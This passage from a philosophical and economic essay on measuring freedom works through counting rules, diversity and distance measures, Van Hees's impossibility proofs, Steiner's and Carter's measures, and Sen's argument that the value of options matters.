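| Far left only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Centre only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Both extremes only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 6 |
| All but the far right | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 9 |
| All five | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Weighted attributes give plausible answers in every row and for the commuters. But we chose the weights to get these answers, and other weights would have given different ones.

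Ecologists also use diversity measures that are unsuitable for measuring freedom. On measures such as Shannon entropy, adding many flies of one species to a mixed population can lower its diversity, because individuals are then spread less evenly across species. Nehring and Puppe call this a relative conception of diversity. A car buyer does not become less free when the dealer orders more red cars, so a measure of freedom needs what they call the absolute conception, on which additions never lower diversity.

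### Van Hees's impossibility proofs

Several of these measures abandon Pattanaik and Xu's framework. Van Hees asked whether one could keep it and change only the independence axiom, making it sensitive to distance. His restricted independence axiom covers two cases in which an option x is added to both of the option sets A and B. If A and B offered equal freedom before the addition, A should then offer at least as much as B exactly when x is at least as far from A as from B. If A already offered strictly more freedom, it should still offer strictly more after the addition, provided x is at least as far from A as from B.

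To apply the axiom, we need to define the distance between an option and a set. The natural definition is the distance to the set's nearest member, since a red car adds little to any set that contains a blue one. Van Hees proved that this definition leads to a contradiction once there are four evenly spaced options. These options, labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, could be opinions on a scale or holidays of one to four weeks.

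1. By the singleton axiom, $\{1\} \sim \{4\}$.
2. Add 3 to both. It is two steps from 1 and one step from 4, so $\{1,3\} \succ \{3,4\}$.
3. Add 2 to both. It is one step from the nearest member of each set, so the first set keeps its lead and $\{1,2,3\} \succ \{2,3,4\}$.
4. Now go back to $\{1\} \sim \{4\}$ and add 2 first. It is two steps from 4 and one step from 1, so $\{2,4\} \succ \{1,2\}$.
5. Add 3 to both. It is again one step from the nearest member of each, so $\{2,3,4\} \succ \{1,2,3\}$, which contradicts step 3.

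The proof does not assume that the ranking is complete or even consistent. The two final sets are mirror images, so we would expect them to tie, but which one ranks higher depends on the order in which we add the options. In step 3, adding option 2 fills a gap between 1 and 3 in one set, but extends the range of the other, {3, 4}. The axiom treats the two additions alike because option 2 is the same distance from the nearest member in both cases.

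Martin Weitzman, an economist who wanted to measure biological diversity, had met the same difficulty in 1992. He proposed building a set one member at a time and summing each new member's distance to the nearest one already there. For {1, 2, 3}, adding in the order 1, 2, 3 gives a total of 2, while the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3. As Nehring and Puppe explain, the order makes no difference only if, among any three options, the two greatest distances are equal. Family trees have this property, and so do the commuters' options that started the debate, with distances of 10, 10 and 1. Three evenly spaced opinions have distances of 2, 1 and 1, so their total depends on the order.

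Van Hees then tried other ways of measuring the distance to a set. Measuring to the farthest member instead of the nearest also produces a contradiction with four evenly spaced options. A weighted average of the nearest and farthest distances fails with five, under a somewhat stronger axiom. These distances all ignore some members of the set, so he turned to the average and the sum of the distances to all the members.

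With the sum, a ranking that compares sets by the total distance between all pairs of their options satisfies all his axioms. But this measure overvalues near-copies. Suppose people may express opinions at 1 and 9 on a ten-point scale. Adding an opinion at 5 increases the total by $4+4=8$, while adding one at 0.9, almost a copy of the opinion at 1, increases it by $0.1+8.1=8.2$. Van Hees therefore adds a modest requirement, that an option clearly different from everything in the set should add at least as much freedom as one almost identical to a member. Both the average and the sum contradict this requirement, given the further axiom that the more distant of two possible additions to a set adds more freedom. Combining the sum with the nearest distance avoids the contradiction in small sets, but not in larger ones.

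He also showed that if an option's contribution depends on its distance in this way, counting presupposes that all options are equally far apart. The singleton axiom gives $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$. The counting rule also makes $\{x, z\}$ and $\{y, z\}$ tie, and restricted independence allows that tie only if $z$ is equally far from $x$ and $y$. The same holds for any three options. This confirms Pattanaik and Xu's diagnosis, but only for people who already think that differences between options matter. Someone who denies this can count a blue car and a red car as two options without believing that they differ as much as a car and a train.

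The proofs rule out one way of repairing the axioms, which is to judge each added option only by its distance from the set. Distances can still support a consistent measure, and the attribute weights in the table give one for evenly spaced opinions. A set's value there is 3, plus 2 for every gap of one step between successive opinions and 3 for every wider gap. On this measure {1, 3} is worth 6 and {3, 4} is worth 5, but adding 2 brings both to 7. The measure therefore violates restricted independence, which is how it avoids the contradiction. Van Hees mentions that Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu keep the nearest-member distance and avoid his result by using a weaker independence axiom. Their measure ranks sets in the same way as a more general formula of Weitzman's. Nehring and Puppe point out a drawback of that formula, which is that an option can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one.

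Distances between pairs of options are not always enough to measure variety, however. The following example adapts an abstract one from Nehring and Puppe. Suppose flats differ only in whether they have a garden, a balcony, a lift and parking. Jill can choose from four flats: one with none of these, one with a lift and parking, one with a garden and a lift, and one with a balcony and a lift. Jack has the same first three, but his fourth has a garden and parking. In both sets, any two flats differ in exactly two features, so a measure based only on the number of differences between pairs must rank the sets equally. Yet Jill can choose to have or not to have any one of the four features, while Jack can't have a balcony. To see that Jill's set is more varied, we need to know which features the flats have as well as how far apart they are.

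### Who decides what counts as different

All these measures take a similarity relation, a set of distances or a list of weights as given. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, treat the measurement of diversity as descriptive and assume no particular ethical position. That is a fair description of the step from distances to a ranking of sets, but it doesn't explain where the distances come from.

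One might hope to avoid any judgment about which attributes matter by giving them all equal weight. Nehring and Puppe identify an attribute with the group of options that have it, so with $n$ options there are $2^n - 1$ conceivable attributes, one for each non-empty group. If each has a weight of 1, the value of a set A is the number of groups that include at least one of its options:

$$v(A) = 2^n - 2^{\,n-|A|}.$$

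This depends only on the size of A and increases with it, so treating all attributes equally gives the same ranking as the counting rule. With a train, a red car and a blue car, there are seven attributes, and any two of the options together cover six. The two cars share the attribute of being a car, but the train and the red car share the attribute of being "either a train or a red car", which counts equally.

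The best defense of a neutral measure is that some attributes are more natural than others. Nehring and Puppe call "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" entirely artificial, and they would also exclude "weighs an odd number of grams". One can agree without having a view on which animals are better. In biology, common ancestry gives a factual basis for grouping species. Where exact distances are controversial, cruder comparisons may be enough. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists would say a chimpanzee and a bee are exactly twice as dissimilar as a trout and a salmon, but think most would agree that the first pair is more dissimilar.

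Excluding artificial attributes still leaves many natural ones to weigh against each other. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, and whales and sharks both live in the ocean. When each species has the same value on its own, {whale, shark} is more varied than {whale, rhino} only if being a mammal has more weight than living in the ocean. The biological facts don't determine these weights. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that their ranking is only as acceptable as the ordering of dissimilarities it is based on.

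Robert Sugden argued in 1998 that such choices cannot be neutral, an argument that Costella (2023) takes up in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. Whether two options differ depends on which features are relevant in the context, which depends on the values of the person comparing them. Suppose two political parties agree on everything except abortion. A voter who cares only about taxes will see them as nearly identical, while one who cares mainly about abortion will see them as opposites. We can learn from the manifestos where the parties differ, but not whether the difference is large.

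Sugden's argument seems right about the weights, but it doesn't follow that a measure of variety must use preferences between the options. Someone can think abortion is the most important issue in an election and still be undecided between the parties, just as someone can think colour trivial without preferring blue cars to red ones. So a measure of variety doesn't need a ranking of the options, but it does need a judgment about which differences matter. If each voter makes that judgment, the same ballot can offer more freedom to one voter than to another who cares about different issues. If a common standard applies to both, it won't match what at least one of them cares about, and somebody has to explain to that voter why.

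## What counts as one option

All the measures described so far take a list of options as given, but the list depends on how somebody describes the situation. "Going by car" can count as one option, or as a separate option for each colour, speed or route. *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013) compares two people choosing sweets. One can have a red gummy bear or a yellow one, and the other can have a small packet of gummy bears or a large one. Each has two options, but the two lists use different units. Schmidt notes that describing both people's options in the same way does not solve the problem, because different descriptions can give different rankings.

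Suppose Ann can get to work by train, bus or bicycle, while Bob can go by train or car. Ann knows two cycle routes and Bob knows four ways to drive. The train has 100 free seats and the bus has 40.

| How we describe a journey | Ann's options | Bob's options |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 2 |
| Vehicle and route | 4 | 5 |
| Vehicle, route and seat | 142 | 104 |

Ann has more freedom on the first description, Bob on the second, and Ann again on the third. All three lists are proper option sets, because each description covers Ann and Bob in the same way and the options on each list exclude one another. We would normally ignore the seats because hardly anyone cares much where they sit, but that is a judgment about what matters, which counting was supposed to avoid.

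Pattanaik and Xu's axioms apply only once someone has listed the options, so they can't settle what counts as one option. Suppose the trains stop running, so that Bob can only drive. If we count by vehicle, he has one option, and the singleton axiom implies that he is no freer than someone who can only walk to work along one road, but if we count by route, he has four options and is freer than the walker.

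Cote thinks it is an advantage that the formal work leaves "option" undefined, because we can then choose the level of detail that suits our question. Someone comparing freedom of speech in two countries may want to know whether people can criticise the government, not how many different sentences they can utter. Cote accepts that a list of options drawn up this way reflects its author's values, but he points out that the formal approach doesn't require such a list. It does require some list, though, and any judgment that goes into the list also goes into the ranking.

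### Infinitely many options

If we distinguish journeys by speed, there are infinitely many of them, because a car can travel at any speed within a range. Someone who can drive at any speed up to 30 miles per hour then has exactly as many options as someone who can drive at any speed up to 60, because doubling matches each of the first driver's speeds with a different one of the second driver's and leaves none unmatched. Counting therefore can't rank the second driver higher, although set inclusion does.

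Budget sets also contain infinitely many options, so one alternative to counting options is to rank the sets by volume. But volume depends on what counts as one good. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, show that different axioms lead to different numerical measures of such sets.

Suppose one shopper can afford at most 9 loaves of bread or 2 bottles of wine, and another can afford at most 2 loaves or 6 bottles. Each can also buy any mixture that costs no more. With two goods, each budget set is a triangle. The areas are $9 \times 2 / 2 = 9$ and $2 \times 6 / 2 = 6$, so the first shopper has more freedom by this measure. If we count red and white wine as separate goods with the same price, each budget set becomes a pyramid, whose volume is a sixth of the product of the three maximum amounts. The first shopper's volume is $9 \times 2 \times 2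 / 6 = 6$ and the second's is $2 \times 6 \times 6 / 6 = 12$. The second shopper now has more freedom, although neither the shoppers' money nor the prices have changed.

Measuring wine in litres instead of bottles would not change how the two volumes compare, since it multiplies both by the same number. But the comparison can depend on whether red and white wine count as one good or two, which is the same problem as deciding whether two cars are one option or two.

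### Steiner's ratio

Political philosophers ran into the problem while trying to measure how free a person is overall. Steiner (1983), in *How Free*, asks whether a poor farmer in the Appalachians really has more liberty than an inmate of a well-appointed modern prison. His measure takes account of what other people stop someone from doing as well as what that person can do. If $F$ is the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, and $U$ is the number that others do prevent, the person's freedom is

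$$\frac{F}{F+U}.$$

A villager with $F=60$ and $U=40$ scores 0.6, while a city dweller with $F=600$ and $U=900$ scores 0.4, although the city dweller can do ten times as many things. Steiner includes $U$ because he thinks leaving it out would confuse liberty with ability. People in technologically advanced societies can do more than people elsewhere, but other people also stop them from doing more things.

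One can accept this reasoning without accepting Steiner's formula, because, as Cote points out, many formulas rise with $F$ and fall with $U$. Steiner's formula gives a score of 1 to anyone whom nobody obstructs, whether that person can perform ten actions or ten million. The legal and political philosopher Matthew Kramer squares the numerator because he thinks what people can do should carry more weight than what others prevent. The villager then scores $60^2/100 = 36$ and the city dweller $600^2/1500 = 240$, which reverses the ranking. Cote calls the choice of exponent arbitrary.

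Both formulas need $U$ to be finite. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, therefore excludes anything that a person would be unable to do even if nobody interfered. No one can fly around the Milky Way once, or twice, or any other number of times, so counting natural inabilities as unfreedoms would make the denominator infinite. Oddly, the exclusion can raise a person's score on Steiner's ratio without letting her do anything new. If an illness makes 20 of the villager's 40 forbidden actions impossible for her anyway, they no longer count as unfreedoms, and her score rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

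### Carter's physical units

Steiner's formula also requires a way to count actions. Schmidt quotes a well-known puzzle from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe about a man who moves his arm and thereby operates a pump, refills a water supply and poisons the people who drink from it. Has he performed four actions or one? If the answer is four, we can make anybody freer just by thinking of more descriptions of their actions. A second difficulty is that actions divide into smaller ones. Drinking a cup of coffee consists of sips, and each sip consists of still smaller movements.

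Ian Carter tried to solve both problems in his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*. For the problem of multiple descriptions, he followed Donald Davidson, who held that every action is a bodily movement, however many descriptions it has. On this view, Anscombe's man has done one thing. For the problem of infinitely many options, Carter divided space and time into a grid of small units of equal size. An action occupies certain units of the grid, and a person has only finitely many paths through it. Schmidt illustrates the idea with two prisoners, one in a cell of 8 cubic metres and one in a cell of 16. Both cells contain infinitely many points, but the larger one contains twice as many units.

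Counting only bodily movements would leave out much of what people can bring about. Carter therefore gives an action more weight the more space and time its foreseeable effects cover. In Cote's example, if I can set off an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, clapping adds more to my freedom than to yours. Where the effects of different actions overlap, Carter counts the shared region only once. Firing a gun with the left hand or the right sends the same bullet along the same path, so having both hands free gives me little more freedom than having one free.

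Carter also counts combinations of actions instead of single actions. Suppose someone can do a, b or c today and d, e or f tomorrow. Schmidt compares two versions of this case. In the first, today's action fixes tomorrow's, so a can be followed only by d, b only by e, and c only by f. This gives three possible courses of action. In the second, any of today's actions can be followed by any of tomorrow's, which gives nine. Both versions contain the same six single actions, so counting those would not distinguish them.

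Combinations also allow a physical measure to account for threats and penalties. A woman in a repressive society may be able to leave her house, and able to go unpunished, but unable to do both. Kramer uses the same idea to explain how people can lose freedom to a powerful person who never touches them. They can still disobey, but they can't both disobey and keep what the powerful person would take away in response.

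Whether others will interfere is often uncertain. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) describes his measure as aggregating over "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options", so the probability of interference affects how much a combination counts. If there is an even chance that the police will block three of the nine courses of action above, the expected number left open is $6 + 3 \times 0.5 = 7.5$.

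Nobody could carry out such a measurement for a real person. Carter suggests using rougher indicators, such as the market value of a person's possessions and skills. In response to the objection that the measurement is impractical, Kramer and Schmidt argue that we need to know what the indicators are meant to approximate. They add that showing overall freedom to be measurable in principle answers people who think the idea makes no sense.

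Carter believes the physical units make freedom measurable in the way length is, so that we could say how much freer one person is than another. Cote objects that this doesn't follow, even if we can measure the extent of available action exactly. We can measure income exactly too, and more income may always make people better off, but doubling someone's income need not double their well-being.

Counting combinations makes the problem worse. Suppose each unit of space is 8 cubic metres, so one prisoner has one position and the other has two. If we treat the whole day as one period, the first prisoner has one course of action and the second has two. If we divide the day into 24 hours and the second prisoner can change position every hour, he has $2^{24}$ courses of action, or nearly 17 million, while the first still has one. The larger cell offers more freedom either way, but how much more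 depends on the length of a period. Schmidt acknowledges that no size of unit is objectively correct and thinks the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

### Physical overlap and variety

Carter hoped that his rule about overlapping effects would explain why variety seems to matter, without a separate measure of similarity. Twenty-one brands of detergent have mostly the same effects, because they all wash the same clothes. A red car and a blue car take a commuter along the same road, so their effects overlap far more than those of a car and a train.

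Cote shows that how much options overlap often doesn't match how similar they are. In a city where all the restaurants are pizzerias, the options are similar but hardly overlap, because each meal takes place in a different building. In a more cosmopolitan city, a Thai restaurant and a Korean one may be next door to each other. Watching a film and marking students' essays are very different activities, but they take up nearly the same space when someone does them at a computer.

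Kramer raises a further objection, and Schmidt gives a version of it. Someone can cycle to a swimming pool by one route. She would have two courses of action if we added either a second route to the pool or a trip to a leisure centre where she can play laser tag. When each combination counts once, the two additions count equally, although only the leisure centre lets her do something new at the end of the ride.

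Schmidt's solution is to divide time into short overlapping segments and add up the combinations in each. Suppose she goes home afterwards in either case. With two routes to the pool, there are two combinations of a ride and an activity, and one combination of an activity and going home, so the total is three. With the pool and the leisure centre, there are two of each kind of combination, so the total is four.

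Suppose one person is tied to a bed for eighty years and then gets a trillion options for the last two minutes of life, while another has a trillion possible lives that differ from an early age. If we count whole lives, both have the same number of courses of action. The same method of adding up segments gives the second person more freedom, as one would expect. But Schmidt gives no precise rule for choosing the length of the segments.

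### Traffic lights and religion

Some critics think it is a mistake to measure freedom by quantity. Taylor (1979), in *What's wrong with negative liberty*, compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Albania had few traffic lights. Many people in Britain stop at traffic lights every day, but only a minority practise a religion in public. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 900 meet four red lights a day and 100 would attend a weekly service. The lights restrict 25,200 acts a week, and a ban on services would restrict 100. Counting restricted acts could therefore rank Albania as freer than Britain. Taylor finds this absurd, because religion is central to a believer's life and waiting at a red light is trivial. He concludes that judgments of freedom depend on how significant the restricted purposes are.

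Taylor's arithmetic does not apply directly to Carter's measure, which uses combinations of actions and their physical extent. A driver who waits a minute at a red light can still go nearly everywhere she could have gone, slightly later. A ban on religious services with a penalty of ten years in prison removes every course of action that combines attending a service this week with being anywhere outside prison for the next ten years. A government determined to stamp out religion will probably also restrict printing and public meetings.

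This gives the expected ranking of Britain and Albania, but only because of how governments enforce such bans. A state that only locked believers out of one building for an hour a week might restrict less action than its traffic lights do. The content of the ban makes no difference. A ban on chess that was enforced in the same way and blocked as much action would take away as much freedom as a ban on religion.

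Carter accepts that some freedoms are more valuable than others, but he distinguishes their value from the amount of freedom a person has. He argues that if we call Britain freer because religious freedom is valuable, we are saying only that its people have a more valuable freedom. Carter believes that freedom also has value as such, and that a measure can capture this only if it ignores how valuable the particular actions are. His position is consistent, but most people who call one country freer than another would not accept a measure on which losing the freedom to practise a religion could reduce a person's freedom less than having to stop at junctions, depending on how each restriction is enforced.

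Kramer (2003) takes a position between the two in *The Quality of Freedom*. He argues that whether someone is free to do a particular thing is purely a matter of fact, but that nobody can determine the extent of a person's overall freedom without some evaluation. His measure multiplies the physical extent of available action by evaluative weights. Schmidt also defends a measure that combines quantity with evaluation. If we apply weights to the simple count of acts in Taylor's example, the ban outweighs the traffic lights once attending a service counts for more than 252 times as much as driving through a junction. Many people would accept a weight that high, but that weight would not come from any physical fact, and a believer and an atheist might disagree about it.

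Kramer lets a value affect the weights only if freedom in general helps to bring it about or forms part of it. Carter replies that this makes no difference, because the weight on attending a service still depends on the value of being free to do that particular thing. The weight therefore still mixes the value of specific freedoms with the amount of freedom.

Carter's own measure is not wholly free of evaluation either. Robert Sugden, who had rejected neutral measures of variety in 1998, argued in 2003 that action has no neutral metric. Carter replies that his measure is "value-free", because its definition contains no ethical terms, but that it need not be "value-independent", which would mean we could justify choosing it without appealing to ethics. He allows that there may be ethical reasons for measuring action by its physical dimensions. Once we have chosen the grid, we can still measure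 what a person is free to do without asking whether any of it is worth doing.

### Freedom without choice

Part of the disagreement may come from using "freedom" to mean two things. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) complains that economists tend to treat "freedom" as short for "freedom of choice", and argues that separating the two would solve problems raised by Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. On Carter's definitions, a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain more of one without more of the other. Cote explains that freedom depends partly on what others prevent a person from doing, whereas freedom of choice depends only on what the person can do.

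Suppose Jill can only become a teacher because the law bars women from engineering and legal practice. Kate can also only become a teacher, but this is because no other jobs exist, and nobody has barred her from any career. If careers count as actions, Steiner's ratio is $1/3$ for Jill and $1$, the highest possible score, for Kate. Under the singleton axiom, they have equal freedom.

Cote shows how to add prevented options to the economists' framework, by giving each person a second set made up of these options and requiring freedom to fall as that set grows. This requirement conflicts with the singleton axiom, as Jill and Kate illustrate. Cote keeps the axiom because he is certain that two people who have no choice are equally unfree. With Carter's distinction, we don't have to decide between the two principles. Neither Jill nor Kate has any freedom of choice, but Jill has less freedom because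 other people are stopping her. That seems to describe their situation better, though it is still hard to believe that Kate is as free as anyone could be.

Carter thinks the distinction between freedom and freedom of choice may also help to settle how much similarity between options matters. If a commuter who has only a blue car gets a red one, her freedom barely increases on Carter's physical measure, since both cars take her along the same roads. But she does gain a choice of car, even if only between colours. Pattanaik and Xu's monotonicity axiom, under which a second option always adds something, is therefore easier to accept for freedom of choice than for freedom. The distinction does not settle whether a train and a red car offer more freedom of choice than two cars do.

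## Whether terrible options add to freedom

The quality of the options in a set makes no difference under the counting rule. Amartya Sen thought this was reason enough to reject the rule, arguing that we can't say how much freedom a set offers without judging the options in it. He replied to Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), published in the same special journal issue as their theorem, and returned to the subject in a 1991 paper.

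### Sen's examples

Sen holds that two people with only one option each need not be equally free if one option is good and the other is awful. For example, he considers someone who can only hop home less free than someone who can only walk home.

In the other example, one person can choose among three options she sees as great, terrific and wonderful, and another among three she sees as bad, awful and dismal. The counting rule gives them equal freedom, which Sen finds absurd.

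If we call the options g, t, w and b, a, d, this tie follows in three steps from the singleton axiom and the one-way version of independence.

1. $\{g\} \sim \{b\}$. Adding t and w to both gives $\{g,t,w\} \sim \{b,t,w\}$.
2. $\{t\} \sim \{a\}$. Adding b and w to both gives $\{b,t,w\} \sim \{b,a,w\}$.
3. $\{w\} \sim \{d\}$. Adding b and a to both gives $\{b,a,w\} \sim \{b,a,d\}$.

Each step replaces a good option with a bad one and treats the exchange as making no difference. Anyone who agrees with Sen about the two sets of three, and wants a consistent ranking, must give up one of the two axioms. Sen gives up the singleton axiom. Someone else might keep it, arguing that a person with only one option has no freedom of choice, but that the quality of the options matters once there are at least two. That person must reject even one-way independence.

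The example supports the claim that bad options add less freedom than good ones, but it does not show that they add nothing. Suppose we use weighted counting and give each good option a weight of 1 and each bad option 0.1. The good set then scores 3 and the bad set 0.3, as Sen would want, but a set of 31 bad options scores 3.1, which is more than the good set. To rule this out, we would have to give bad options no weight or stop adding up weights.

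### From what freedom is for to how to measure it

Sen's conclusion depends on a view about the purpose of freedom. He uses "capabilities" to mean people's real freedoms to do and be things that, in Foster's summary, they "value and have reason to value".

1. The point of having freedom of choice is to be able to live in ways that one has reason to value.
2. An option that a person has no reason to value does not help her to do this.
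3. A measure of how much freedom she has should reflect how well her options serve the point of having freedom.
4. So the measure should give such an option little or no weight.
5. We can't tell which options these are without valuing them.
6. So a measure of freedom has to use valuations.

Sen had already argued for something close to the fifth step in his 1987 lecture. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they differ greatly in how freely they can move about. Sen concludes that we should look at what people can do and be, such as moving about or being well nourished, and not only at what they own. An overall measure then has to weight these capabilities against one another, which he calls an "inescapably evaluational" problem. This seems right, since being well nourished and being able to travel have no common unit. But Sen was discussing how to weight capabilities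 that are all worth having, and he treated the result as a measure of a person's "advantage". Someone who prefers to count options can agree that advantage depends on valuations and still deny that freedom does.

The second step seems almost indisputable. Foster writes that a larger set gives a person a greater opportunity to get something better, but he adds in a note that this presumes the extra options have positive value. But much depends on how we decide that somebody has no reason to value an option. She may misjudge its value, or it may be dreadful and still better than her other options.

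Sen's critics reject the third step. We can often measure a thing without considering its purpose. Petrol is for driving, but we can measure how much is in a tank without knowing whether the driver has a good reason to travel. In other cases, the purpose determines what we count. Food is for eating, so a sack of sawdust in the larder does not add to the amount of food in the house. Sen in effect treats terrible options like the sawdust. If freedom is more like petrol, his first two steps can be true without implying anything about how to measure freedom.

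### Extent and value

Van Hees and Wissenburg (1999), in *Freedom and Opportunity*, take the second view. They argue that measures that account for the quality of options differ in their moral standards for options, not in their conceptions of freedom. They therefore propose to separate what freedom means from how valuable an option set is. On this view, the person with three wonderful options has more valuable freedom than the person with three dismal ones, but not more freedom.

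Carter makes the same distinction when he replies to Taylor about traffic lights and religion. Garnett explains Carter's two terms for it in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. The specific value of a freedom is its value as the freedom to do some particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street. Its non-specific value is its value simply as freedom. The person with the dismal options has freedoms of little specific value, but this doesn't determine how much freedom she has.

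Sen uses valuations to measure the extent of a person's freedom, even though in 1987 he separated that extent from its importance to her well-being. The two positions are compatible, because Jill's freedom can shrink when she loses a career she would never have chosen, and shrink by more if the career was attractive than if it was miserable.

His examples are less decisive than they look, though, because the good options in them may bring further options. Someone who can walk home can probably also carry shopping, take a longer route or stop to talk to a neighbour, while someone who has to hop can do little of this. A measure that ignored quality could therefore still rank the walker as freer. To isolate quality, we need to compare two people who each have exactly one course of action open to them. Suppose one will spend the evening at a concert and the other at the dentist, and neither has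 any say in what happens there. The first has a much better evening, but it is no longer obvious that she is freer.

The same goes for the sets of three. Terrific careers bring money and contacts, which lead to more choices later. When a person chooses between three flavours of ice cream and nothing else depends on the choice, she clearly has better options if she loves all three than if she hates them all, but it is less clear that she has more freedom. Sen's judgment keeps some appeal even here, since a diner who can't stand anything on the menu might well complain that she has no real choice.

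Ordinary usage gives the critics some support. Many people in Ferreira and colleagues' survey thought that an inferior hospital added freedom without making the insurance plan better. But a hospital can be inferior without being terrible, and the respondents might have answered differently if the extra hospital had killed most of its patients.

### More ways to die

Suppose a prisoner is due to die by lethal injection. The authorities then let him choose burning at the stake instead, and later add eight more methods, all as painful as burning. Under the counting rule, he has gone from no choice to ten options, and now has more freedom of choice than Jill, who can choose between only three careers. This is harder to accept than the tie in Sen's example.

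Carter's measure of physically possible action does much better. The ten methods differ for only a few minutes, after which the prisoner can do nothing, whereas Jill's three careers lead to decades of different activities. The prisoner therefore has almost no freedom compared with Jill, and we can conclude this without judging how good anyone's options are.

Carter's measure still implies that the choice of burning gives the prisoner slightly more freedom, assuming it lets him do something he could not otherwise do. If the prison announced that it had increased his freedom, most people would take it as a cruel joke. This fits Sen's view that a worthless option adds nothing. Carter could answer that the announcement is true but misleading, because people would assume that the added freedom is worth something to the prisoner. Both explanations account for the reaction, so the case is strong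 evidence against counting options but only weak evidence against separating the extent of freedom from its value.

A simple version of Sen's argument has a problem if the execution methods are added in the reverse order. Suppose the original sentence is death by burning, and the authorities add lethal injection as an option. The new option is terrible, but the prisoner has good reason to want it. A measure that gave no weight to options below some standard of decency would show no gain in freedom. So besides sorting options into worthwhile and worthless ones in advance, we need to compare each option with the alternatives, as Sen's own formal ranking does by using the person's preferences.

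Valuing options can also produce mistakes in the other direction, by counting comfort as freedom. In Steiner's comparison of a poor farmer with the inmate of a comfortable prison, suppose the inmate has three excellent ways to spend the day, each with a weight of 10, and the farmer has twenty dreary ones, each with a weight of 1. The inmate scores 30 and the farmer 20, so the inmate is ranked as freer. Sen could reply that the farmer can leave and the inmate can't, and that people have strong reason to value being able to go where they like. That is a good reply, but it works only if the weights reflect the value of not being confined as well as how pleasant each activity is.

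### A ban on something nobody wants

Unwanted options are not always terrible. Suppose a town forbids its residents to wear two hats at once, which none of them has ever wanted to do. This law reduces every resident's freedom under the counting rule, but not under a measure that gives unwanted options no weight. Most people would probably say that the law restricts the residents' freedom, if only trivially, which seems to favour Carter.

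Sen can explain the reaction differently. In 1987 he allowed that there may be something "especially obnoxious" about one person deliberately violating another's freedom, even when what people can do overall remains much the same. The residents may resent the interference rather than the loss of the option. To test this, suppose there is no ban, but the town has become so windy that a second hat always blows off. The residents can do exactly what they could do under the ban, yet hardly anyone would say the wind had made them less free.

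Carter can also explain this difference, so it does not settle the matter in Sen's favour. On his account, freedom depends partly on what other people prevent us from doing, and the wind is not a person. We therefore learn more from the ban about the importance of interference than about whether worthless options add to freedom.

It is risky to assume that an option has no value because nobody has chosen it. Sen gives the example of somebody who prefers *The Times* to every other newspaper. If the government ordered people to read only *The Times*, he might switch to another paper, or give up newspapers if he couldn't get one. An official who looked at what he had read before the order would conclude that he had lost nothing.

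Garnett gives several reasons for a state not to rely too heavily on its own judgments about what is valuable. For example, the state may be wrong, everyone can learn from the discoveries of people who try unusual ways of living, and it is illegitimate to force people to submit for reasons they could reasonably reject. These are reasons to protect options that nobody now wants, even if we find nothing good about those options in particular.

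These arguments apply much more strongly to the two hats than to burning at the stake. Fashions change, and someone may find a use for a second hat, but a more painful death is much less likely to have advantages we have overlooked. Garnett quotes a similar remark by Kramer, who accepts that people sometimes misjudge particular freedoms but says their judgments are very often correct. Someone can therefore give some weight to options that people merely don't want without giving the same weight to plainly terrible ones.

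### How much of the dispute is verbal

Part of the disagreement between Sen and Carter is verbal. Carter may say "more valuable freedom" where Sen says "more freedom." In the example of the great and dismal options, they agree about how many options each person has and whose options are better, so Van Hees and Wissenburg's diagnosis fits that case well.

Sen discusses a similar dispute in his 1987 lecture. The economist Frank Knight thought it "a clear misuse of words" to say that someone who can't afford an object has lost freedom, and preferred to say that the person lacks power. But he also thought that the freedom to do something is meaningless without the means to do it. Sen responds that the choice of word may not matter, as long as we give "power" the importance we would otherwise have given to positive freedom. He adds that freedom is an attractive idea partly because people take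 it to mean what a person can actually do, so it may be unfair to define the word narrowly and still rely on its wide appeal.

Someone who measures the extent of freedom without considering the quality of the options can't assume that a higher score is better just because it is a score for freedom. If they instead build valuations into the measure, they can't present the result as a neutral finding about how free people are.

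Carter thinks there is reason to care how much freedom people have, apart from the value of the particular things they are free to do, but this is disputed. Later sections return to whether he is right. If he is wrong, a measure that ignores quality may be coherent, but it is hard to see why anyone would use it. If he is right, a single total weighted by quality will hide an important difference in how much freedom people have, since a few excellent options could score the same as many mediocre ones. His view also requires that the extent of freedom can be measured without valuing the options, which is doubtful because it is hard to decide what counts as one option.

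### Policies that maximise or protect freedom

The choice of measure matters in practice when a law or a target mentions freedom. According to Garnett, many liberals think the state should not leave people worse off in terms of liberty without a good reason, and should stay neutral on at least some questions about what is worth doing. A state that follows both principles needs a measure of liberty that does not take sides on those questions.

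An agency that had to maximise the number of options could do so by adding trivial ones. Garnett imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers a large choice of fonts and layouts for the marriage licence. By number alone, this state could offer more marriage options than one that allowed same-sex marriage and had a single standard form. Garnett uses the case to show that variety matters. A measure of variety might correct the ranking, but as with red and blue cars, we would first have to agree that the sex of one's spouse is a more important difference than the font.

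Sen's own comparisons between countries depend on a judgment of this kind. In 1984 South Africa had an income of \$2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years. Sri Lanka's figures were \$360 and 70 years. Sen concludes that Sri Lanka offered much more freedom to live long. He acknowledges that life expectancy measures what people achieve rather than what they are free to achieve, but considers it a good indicator because people who can live longer typically do. We can infer freedom from life expectancy only if we know that people want to live, and it would be silly for a government to ignore that for the sake of neutrality.

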